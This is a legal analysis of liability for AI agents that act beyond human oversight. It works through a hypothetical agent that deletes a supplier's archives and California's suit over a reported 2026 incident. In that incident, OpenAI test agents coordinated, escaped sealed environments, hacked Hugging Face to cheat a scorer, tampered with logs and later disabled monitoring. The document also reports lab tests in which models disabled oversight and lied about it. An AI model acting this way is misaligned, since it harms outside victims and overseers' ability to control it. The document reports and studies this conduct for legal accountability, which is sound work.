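# Can existing law govern AI systems that act beyond human oversight?

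## What the law needs in order to hold someone responsible

Legal responsibility for harm usually depends on what a person knew, intended, could have foreseen or could have controlled. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal it is given by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little or no step-by-step human approval. It can do damage that nobody who built or ran it chose or expected, as apparently happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anyone deciding who is responsible must then look at what was known, intended, foreseeable or controllable by the developer (the company that trained or built the system) or the deployer (the company that put it to use), which may be the same company.

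*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The agent picks the means, changes them as new information comes in, and can call on other software or recruit other agents. Employers also leave the means to their staff and have always answered for the results. But Reed and colleagues argue that an agent is harder to anticipate than an employee, because it may mistake a correlation for a cause, its tolerance for risk may differ from that of the firm using it, and no reliable record exists of why it acted.

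In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer called Norwell tells its agent to cut the cost of cloud storage. The agent finds eleven years of business records belonging to a supplier, Castle Joinery, in an account that Norwell pays for and the two companies share. Nobody at Norwell has ever opened the files. The agent classes them as waste and deletes them along with the backups. Nobody told the agent to touch the files, nobody was watching it, and its developer, a separate company, had never heard of Castle. No contract covers the loss.

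### Unpredictable, unsupervised or resistant to correction

Human oversight means that people can follow what a system is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop or correct it in time. A system can be beyond oversight in different ways. People may be unable to predict exactly what it will do. It may run without anyone checking its steps as it takes them. Or it may resist correction by concealing what it does, disabling monitoring or continuing after someone tries to stop it.

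Norwell's agent was unpredictable and unsupervised, but nothing in the story makes it resistant. Had a manager looked at the log after two hundred deletions and pressed stop, the deletions would have stopped. (That nobody looked was Norwell's own choice, which will matter when Castle sues.)

Lawyers who call AI "autonomous" mostly mean that it is unpredictable. In a January 2026 draft, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *UKJT consultation*, a note on the draft by the law firm CMS, the word was meant to cover three features: the output can't be predicted from the input, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output. An ordinary picture generator arguably fits that description, even though anyone can close it.

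Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, use the same example to distinguish predicting a program's exact output from predicting what kind of output it will produce. Nobody can predict the particular picture, because it depends partly on random noise, but everybody knows that the program will make a picture. They argue that newer agents are less predictable because the route to the result varies as well as the result. Even so, these varied routes need not include one that blocks the off switch. A system needs specific abilities to resist when a person intervenes, and observers' inability to predict its behavior doesn't show that it has them.

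The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists three conditions that would all have to be met for a system to escape control: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. An erratic system can lack all three. But unpredictability makes resistance to control harder to rule out, since developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

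Resistance to oversight can also be foreseeable. In laboratory tests that the report describes, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. A developer who has read those results can foresee this kind of conduct, though not the exact steps a model would take.

The same report defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes this from errors made by present systems. It also distinguishes active loss of control, where systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in one definition. Incident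 reports use the phrase more loosely, for any episode in which a system leaves its permitted limits, even if someone quickly shuts it down.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises much of this writing for never defining control. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so control is a matter of degree and different parties can have different amounts of it. On that view, Castle lost control of its records while Norwell could still switch off the agent. The definition is a useful corrective, but it also counts a great deal of ordinary misfortune as "loss of control". The related phrase "meaningful human control", which Reed and colleagues quote from a 2026 review for the UK's financial regulator, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

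### The routes to responsibility

None of the usual routes to liability holds the AI system itself responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI's position in tort law (the law of civil wrongs, under which victims sue for compensation) to that of dogs: both can cause injury, but the law treats both as objects, so any liability falls on someone else. The routes differ in what a claimant or prosecutor must prove about that party.

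Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists the requirements in English law as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains that in the United States a company owes a general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected and done, so what the defendant actually thought is not decisive.

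Castle would therefore point to the precautions that Norwell skipped. The agent had permission to delete files in a shared account, no human had to approve bulk deletions, and the agent could access the backups. Norwell would reply that nobody could have expected the agent to mistake a supplier's archive for rubbish. Much would then depend on how specifically a defendant must foresee the harm, and lawyers disagree about that. Castle would also have to persuade the court, as it would if no AI were involved, that deleting data counts as damage to property and not purely financial loss, for which negligence law gives narrower protection.

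Suing the developer in negligence raises a different difficulty. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may not know the limitations. Here, the developer may have known that its agent sometimes deletes too much, but only Norwell knew whose files were in the account.

Product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defective product. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) applies the three usual kinds of defect to software: bad design, faulty manufacture, and inadequate warnings or instructions. These rules focus on the product, but what the maker did or knew can still matter. Under American law, a claimant generally proves a bad design by showing that the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer one, and a missing warning counts only if the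 maker knew or should have known of the danger. Castle could argue that an agent able to erase whole archives without asking for confirmation is badly designed, but it would first have to show that the agent is a product. The 2018 paper reported one scholar's conclusion that product rules fit AI only partly, and the European Union has since revised its legislation on defective products.

Strict liability is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. It typically attaches to a source of danger and not to the conduct that created it, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019). Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, and who is liable even after taking reasonable precautions. The claimant needs to show little about the defendant except that he ran the activity or kept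 the animal. For a domestic animal, however, the American rule that Mukherjee and Chang cite imposes strict liability only on a keeper who knows, or has reason to know, that the particular animal is abnormally dangerous. Castle would probably fail with a strict liability claim, because a tool for tidying up storage looks far less dangerous than dynamite. Weil proposes extending strict liability to frontier AI development.

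Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for a wrong an employee commits in the course of the job. Suppose a clerk at Norwell had carelessly deleted the files. Castle could sue Norwell without showing that any manager did anything wrong. If software had deleted them instead, that claim would fail, because it requires a wrong and software cannot commit one in law. Calling the software an "agent" does not help. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that agency in the legal sense needs consent, fiduciary duties (roughly, duties of loyalty) and a shared understanding between two legal persons. Castle would have to find a careless human elsewhere in Norwell, perhaps the employee who set the permissions. So a firm that automates a job may escape a liability it had when a person did the work, an odd result and one of the better arguments for reform.

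For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must prove a state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. In many countries it is an offence to delete another company's data without authority, but Norwell's manager intended to reduce a bill. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the general case, in which a user sets a lawful objective and the agent commits what would be a crime while pursuing it. The agent cannot have a guilty mind, the user did not have one, and the developer did not know about the job. The answer could change if the agent had wiped another supplier's files a month earlier and the manager, knowing this, ran it again. Where recklessness is enough for the offence, a prosecutor could then argue that the manager was reckless.

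Other rules apply before any harm occurs. Licensing, the strictest form, bars an activity or product release until a public authority approves it. Testing, certification and duties to keep a human in charge are also preventive. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on responsible AI has favoured such tools over the question of who pays afterwards. A regulator can enforce these rules even if nobody has been harmed, though a fine would not restore any lost records. If the law required human approval for bulk deletions, Norwell would be in breach from the day it switched the agent on, even if Castle lost no files.

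Preventive rules still depend on somebody knowing the risks and being able to act on them. In all the regulatory systems that Reed and colleagues studied, a firm is expected to identify risks, install safeguards, monitor for failure and correct what goes wrong. Reed and colleagues cite the scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that one responsible body must have knowledge and control at the same time. In Norwell's case, one company had the knowledge and another had the control.

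### Matthias's responsibility gap

The suspicion that some harms will pass through every one of these routes has a standard philosophical statement. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines produce harms for which nobody can justly answer. He treats moral and legal responsibility together for the most part. His argument runs like this:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she has control over it, which means that she knows the particular facts and can freely choose among alternatives in the light of them.
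2. With an ordinary machine somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for its normal working and the manufacturer answers for departures from it.
3. A learning machine alters its own rules while it operates, in response to its surroundings. Neither manufacturer nor operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
4. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine has better information than the supervisor, works too fast, or would be pointless if a person had to check everything.
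5. Society will not give such machines up.

There is therefore a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls well enough to be responsible for. Matthias's best example is a lift in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's performance will converge on the optimum over time, but it could not have predicted that wait. Matthias does not count such mistakes as defects, because they are part of how the lift learns.

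Agents built on language models mostly do not rewrite themselves in this way while they work. Their unpredictability comes from randomness in their output and from what they encounter during a task, but it affects the third premise in much the same way.

Critics dispute the first premise, particularly the idea that responsibility requires control over, or prediction of, the particular act. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes models of responsibility based on intention and culpability, which require actual knowledge of the particular facts, from models based on risk and negligence, which require only that the person caused the damage and could have understood and avoided reasonably foreseeable consequences. Matthias took his condition from the first group and applied it to liability in general. In a negligence case, no court would expect a builder who left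 a trench unfenced to have predicted who would fall in or when.

Two of Matthias's own footnotes give the critics grounds to object. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point", although a tort lawyer would consider it nearly the whole point. In the other, he concedes that the lift's behaviour is statistically predictable, but replies that this does not help because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors. Yet a court or an insurer would want to know the failure rate when judging whether somebody took enough care. His example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer is weaker still, since its designers knowingly accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. They therefore knew what kind of error to expect, even though they could not tell which patients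 it would affect.

This answers only part of the argument. Suppose a developer tests thoroughly, gives full warnings and limits what its agent can access, but the agent still causes a kind of harm that nobody anticipated. Nobody is then liable in negligence, and someone is strictly liable only where legislators or courts have extended strict liability to such cases. For crimes with a mental element, the first premise is close to a statement of the law, which may be why the gap has persisted most there. Even when a victim is fully compensated, there may be nobody to punish. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), in a short survey of replies to Matthias, lists John Danaher's work on such "retribution gaps" in criminal law.

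## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's suit against OpenAI

### What the agents did in July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting serious hacking because it wanted to estimate the most they could do, as it explained when it first disclosed the incident (OpenAI, 2026). It meant most agents to work alone, in sealed environments without direct internet access.

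Many of the agents nevertheless found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Citing OpenAI's technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

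The cheating was also pointless, because the attack on Hugging Face did not raise any agent's score. Most of the agents already had the right answers, which were easy to work out from public code. They carried on because they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent had found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

Hugging Face's staff, helped by their own AI agents, were the first to detect the intrusion. They stopped it, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and that its investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both may be partly right. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison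 (2026) interprets a talk that OpenAI gave in August to mean that its staff investigated internally, contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, and learned from the reply that their own agents were the attackers. In either version, the attack had been over for about a week by the time OpenAI found out.

OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and the people on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI says the leaders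 handling the outage did not know about the original board or its significance.

The agents were unpredictable and, for practical purposes, unsupervised. It is less clear that they resisted correction. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, but did so to trick the scorer. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later deactivated and encrypted the research model. The incident was a loss of control in the loose sense used in incident reports, but it fell well short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s stricter definition.

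In the same month, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own infrastructure, and during the Hugging Face attack they used four accounts on four other services. California also alleges that OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Cohere, another AI developer, said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

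### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack a crime but said he did not want a court fight. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview, says that his company has about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. According to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for 'radical transparency'*, he instead asked OpenAI to publicly release the agents' traces (the step-by-step records of what they did) and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. OpenAI had by then given Hugging Face access to its restricted programme for security work. A small company that depends on the goodwill of large AI developers has obvious reasons to prefer that kind of settlement.

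Hugging Face would have had some chance of winning a lawsuit. In negligence, the duty of care looks the easiest element to prove, because OpenAI's own activity endangered Hugging Face. To show breach, Hugging Face could point to the decision of 27 June to let the test continue. Loss might be harder to prove because the cost of investigating an intrusion and replacing credentials is largely financial. The hypothetical Castle Joinery faced the same obstacle over its deleted files. A claim under federal hacking law would depend on someone's state of mind.

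Hugging Face also could not simply have treated the agents like OpenAI's employees. LASST, an AI safety group, has since come close to doing so in a suit it brought over the same hack at the end of September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit. The argument fails as a statement of vicarious liability, because software cannot commit the wrong for which an employer would answer. It works better as a statement about defences, since California law bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Even without that defence available to the developer, the claimant still has to prove the claim.

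To judge whether OpenAI took reasonable care, a court would need evidence of what its staff knew in May and June, which OpenAI holds. Hugging Face has records from its own servers of more than 17,000 separate actions by the attacking agents, but these don't show what OpenAI's staff knew.

Outside researchers have investigated part of what happened at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune points out in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked them to look only at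 7 to 13 July. Most of the warning signs came earlier, and the public knows about those mainly from OpenAI's own report.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises what METR has since said a thorough inquiry would need. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A claimant in an American lawsuit can get at least the documents and interviews through court-ordered disclosure, but only if its claim survives an early motion to dismiss. It must then pay experts to read the logs of some 1,200 agents. State attorneys general are better placed because they can demand documents before they sue.

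### The claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, together with up to 100 defendants whom the state may name later. No court has tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI concedes in its own reports that the attack happened, that safeguards had been lowered and that its staff missed signs, but the legal significance of those facts is contested.

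California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable, could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and could take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. The state says OpenAI nonetheless removed the protections that its public models have, put the models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed the evidence that agents were getting out.

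Matthias argues that nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does, because nobody can predict it. California treats the same unpredictability as a warning that OpenAI had and should have acted on. Which of them is right depends on how specific a prediction the law requires. In June nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would spend a weekend attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. But it was easy to foresee that agents told to hack, with their filters off, might hack something outside the test. OpenAI evidently did foresee this, since it sealed the environment.

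In OpenAI's defence, a company can foresee that a barrier might fail without having good reason to think that a particular one will. The way the agents organised themselves was also new. Even Delangue, whose company was the victim, said "It felt very weird and unprecedented to us" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. And the warning signs look clearer now than they could have to an engineer on call in June. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI concedes there that an earlier response was possible, but not that a reasonable company would have made one.

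The alert of 27 June is the hardest fact for OpenAI to defend against, in part because no one had to predict the agents' misbehavior. A tool reported that they were already misbehaving, and people investigated the report and let the test continue.

California is suing under public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are general laws, far older than California's rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Oddly, the state does not plead negligence, the form of liability in which foreseeability usually matters most.

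### Public nuisance

A public nuisance in California is something that interferes with health, safety or the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and it is generally unreasonable if the harm outweighs the activity's benefits. Polluted air and blocked roads are traditional examples. The state can ask a court to order the nuisance's removal, or "abatement".

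According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe development, training and testing led to unauthorised access to outside systems, and that the benefit to society of unsafe testing doesn't justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. This ground is attractive because it concerns a dangerous condition, so the state doesn't have to explain why the agents acted as they did or show that anyone at OpenAI chose those actions.

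A defendant's knowledge can still matter. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against paint manufacturers, relying on the fact that they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. That may be one reason California alleges at the start of its complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

California's difficulty is showing harm to the public, because OpenAI's agents are known to have harmed only a handful of organisations, each of which could in principle bring its own claim. To show an effect on "a considerable number of people", the state has to rely on the risk of future harm. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta spoke of possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks. The state argues that almost any service connected to the internet could suffer in a future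 incident. Courts do sometimes stop dangerous activities, such as storing explosives unsafely, before anyone is injured. But they will want to know how likely the harm is, and neither side can reliably estimate that.

### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of the three is enough. Despite its name, the law applies even when no competitor is involved.

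A practice is unlawful under this statute if it breaks some other law, which the state can then enforce through this one. California claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to get into other people's systems without permission. If the state relies on a hacking statute, it must prove whatever intent or knowledge that statute requires, which is again difficult because nobody at OpenAI chose the targets. The test for unfairness is looser. Courts have often weighed a practice's harm against its usefulness, so the argument would be much the same as for the nuisance claim.

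The fraud claim is probably the state's best, and it depends little on whether anyone could have predicted the agents' behaviour. "Fraudulent" here means likely to mislead the public, so the state need not prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive. California alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it failed to follow its own internal policies. A court can decide this by comparing what the company said with what it did. Part of that comparison is already easier because OpenAI has admitted, according to NPR, that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

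However, this claim is based on a false assurance rather than on the dangerous test itself, so a company that had promised nothing about its testing would not be liable under it, even if its agents had done the same thing.

### Over 80 incidents, and $2,500 for each

The complaint says that OpenAI "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". California says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office. The figure is higher than any OpenAI has disclosed publicly and than the number of incidents outside researchers have found, according to NPR.

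Bonta's statements to the press referred to "80 known incidents" and "at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds like 80 attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. They might include an agent that reached a public website without permission as well as one that stole a password. California says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. If that is accurate, the state's attorney general still doesn't have the details, even though he has the best reason to want them and the legal power to demand them.

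California is seeking an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. It also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, return money or property it obtained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face. NPR also mentions damages, but the title of the complaint does not list them.

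The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Purely as an illustration, suppose that the court found exactly 80 incidents, counted each as one violation, and held both named defendants liable for all of them:

80 violations × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power worth 250 times as much. The actual fine could be very different, because the court would decide what counts as a violation. If it counted each misleading statement, or each person who read one, the fine could be much larger, which is another reason to watch the fraud claim. But if it counted incidents, the fine would give a company of OpenAI's size almost no reason to change. Having to give up profits might cost OpenAI more, although it is hard to say what the company earned by testing a model it never sold.

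The injunction is therefore the part of the case most likely to affect what happens next, but it would also be the hardest to write. A judge could order OpenAI never to lose control of an agent again, but developers cannot currently guarantee that, so the order would be of little use. A more workable order would list precautions, such as isolating the test environment from the internet, having somebody read the agents' messages during tests, or stopping a run when an alert comes in. The court would then be writing safety rules for one company, enforceable through contempt. It would need expert help to write them and to revise them whenever the technology changed.

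### OpenAI's reply and the defences open to it

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said on the day of the suit that it seemed to single out OpenAI for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the steps he named, including published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions. This is a reasonable reply to bad publicity, but the point about other companies is a weak legal defence, since a practice can be unreasonable even if the whole industry follows it. The point also bears on foreseeability, where it could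 hurt OpenAI as well as help it, because if every major developer has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly claim to have been surprised by it.

OpenAI's defenses in another case would be of little help against California's suit. Families, survivors, the province of British Columbia and a school district are suing OpenAI over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because it had closed the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. In the week of California's suit, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss those 41 claims. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it had no duty to warn the police, ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, and the constitutional guarantee of free speech protects conversations with a chatbot. California does not plead product liability, so it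 matters little whether ChatGPT is a product. The argument about a duty to warn concerns harm done by a customer, whereas OpenAI's own test caused the harm in California's case. The free speech defense doesn't fit either, because breaking into a server isn't speech.

OpenAI has better arguments than these. One is that the tests are useful and it has to run them with the filters off. Nobody can decide what safeguards a model needs before release without finding out what it can do with none, and governments want developers to find out. This argument matters because both the nuisance claim and the unfairness claim depend on weighing harm against usefulness. California would answer that it objects to the weak containment and the lack of supervision, which mattered more with the filters off.

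Another objection is that the danger has passed. OpenAI has locked away the research model and tightened its test environments, and in September it said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. A court may see little point in abating a nuisance that no longer exists. But OpenAI could reverse these measures at any time, and the state can point to trouble since July. Associated Press reports that California cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents come closer to resisting oversight than the July ones do.

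OpenAI can also argue that nuisance law is the wrong law for this case. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products. California's courts have read nuisance law more broadly, as the lead paint case shows. The facts also fit nuisance better here than in either of those cases, because OpenAI ran a dangerous activity on its own premises and the danger got out, much like fumes from a factory, rather than selling a product that customers then misused.

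The case remains at the stage of allegations, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

### Other states and private plaintiffs

Before California sued, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including any notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves, and warned of sanctions if evidence disappeared (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop this kind of testing until it had shown it could do so in a controlled way. They said only that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and their letter was not an order, so OpenAI was free to ignore the demand about testing.

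Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further later that month and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as the main law in question. Like California, Alabama is using a law about how businesses treat consumers to investigate a break-in at another company. These are the laws attorneys general can enforce, and they were written with false advertising in mind.

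Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the intrusion, over harm to ChatGPT's users. Its suit makes the claims that California left out, including negligence and strict liability, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that this motion was still pending. Eight more states sued over ChatGPT in October. They also want to restrict future development, and are asking for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

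Private plaintiffs have made the most ambitious request. On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the same Unfair Competition Law that California used four days later. They want the court to forbid all five companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their best current model. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property through the practice they complain of. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. That claimed loss is a weak basis for halting an industry, and a judge who doubts it could dismiss the case without deciding whether the companies can control their systems.

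## Hacking law and automated contracts, where the rule depends on a state of mind

The main federal statute on computer break-ins requires proof of intent, unlike the claims that make up most of California's case against OpenAI. State of mind also matters in parts of contract law. For example, a party that made a mistake can sometimes escape a contract by showing that the other side knew about it. When software carried out the break-in or made the contract, a court has to decide whose state of mind to examine, and it may find that nobody had the required one.

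### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American federal law against hacking. One of its central offences covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, so Hugging Face would find loss easier to prove than in a negligence claim, but it would have trouble proving that the access was intentional.

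A hacking conviction doesn't require the defendant to have intended all the consequences. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread from computer to computer by exploiting security flaws. It copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed machines across the United States. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, even though he hadn't meant to damage them. By contrast, OpenAI's agents had permission to attack the programs in its test, and as far as anyone knows, nobody at the company meant them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

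A company has no mind, so courts usually look at what its employees knew and wanted. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), observes that intent is hard to attribute to a company that did not know what its agent was doing. OpenAI had some idea because of the 27 June alert. Letting the test continue may have been careless or even reckless, but that is very different from intending a break-in at another company two weeks later.

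One offence in the Act covers recklessly damaging a computer, but it doesn't fill this gap because it applies only to a person who entered the computer intentionally.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP, in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, that a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. Many American courts set a lower standard for recklessness, requiring only that the defendant consciously ignored a substantial risk, which would be easier to prove. Under either standard, OpenAI could point out that it had sealed the test environment. That defence would be weaker for a company that ran the same test now with the same barriers.

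Law firms cited by The Indian Express say no court has yet decided how to find intent when a program rather than a person carries out an intrusion. A judge might in theory look for intent in the program itself. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP he doesn't think courts are likely to do that yet.

### Who "accessed" Amazon?

The first federal appeals court to apply the Act to AI agents decided the case without ruling on intent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and includes an AI assistant. If the user asks for something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release to keep its AI products out of the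 store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity then chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Following an earlier Supreme Court case, it took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one. The user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers, but Perplexity's servers never did. The court therefore held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was unlikely to win under either the federal Act or its Californian counterpart.

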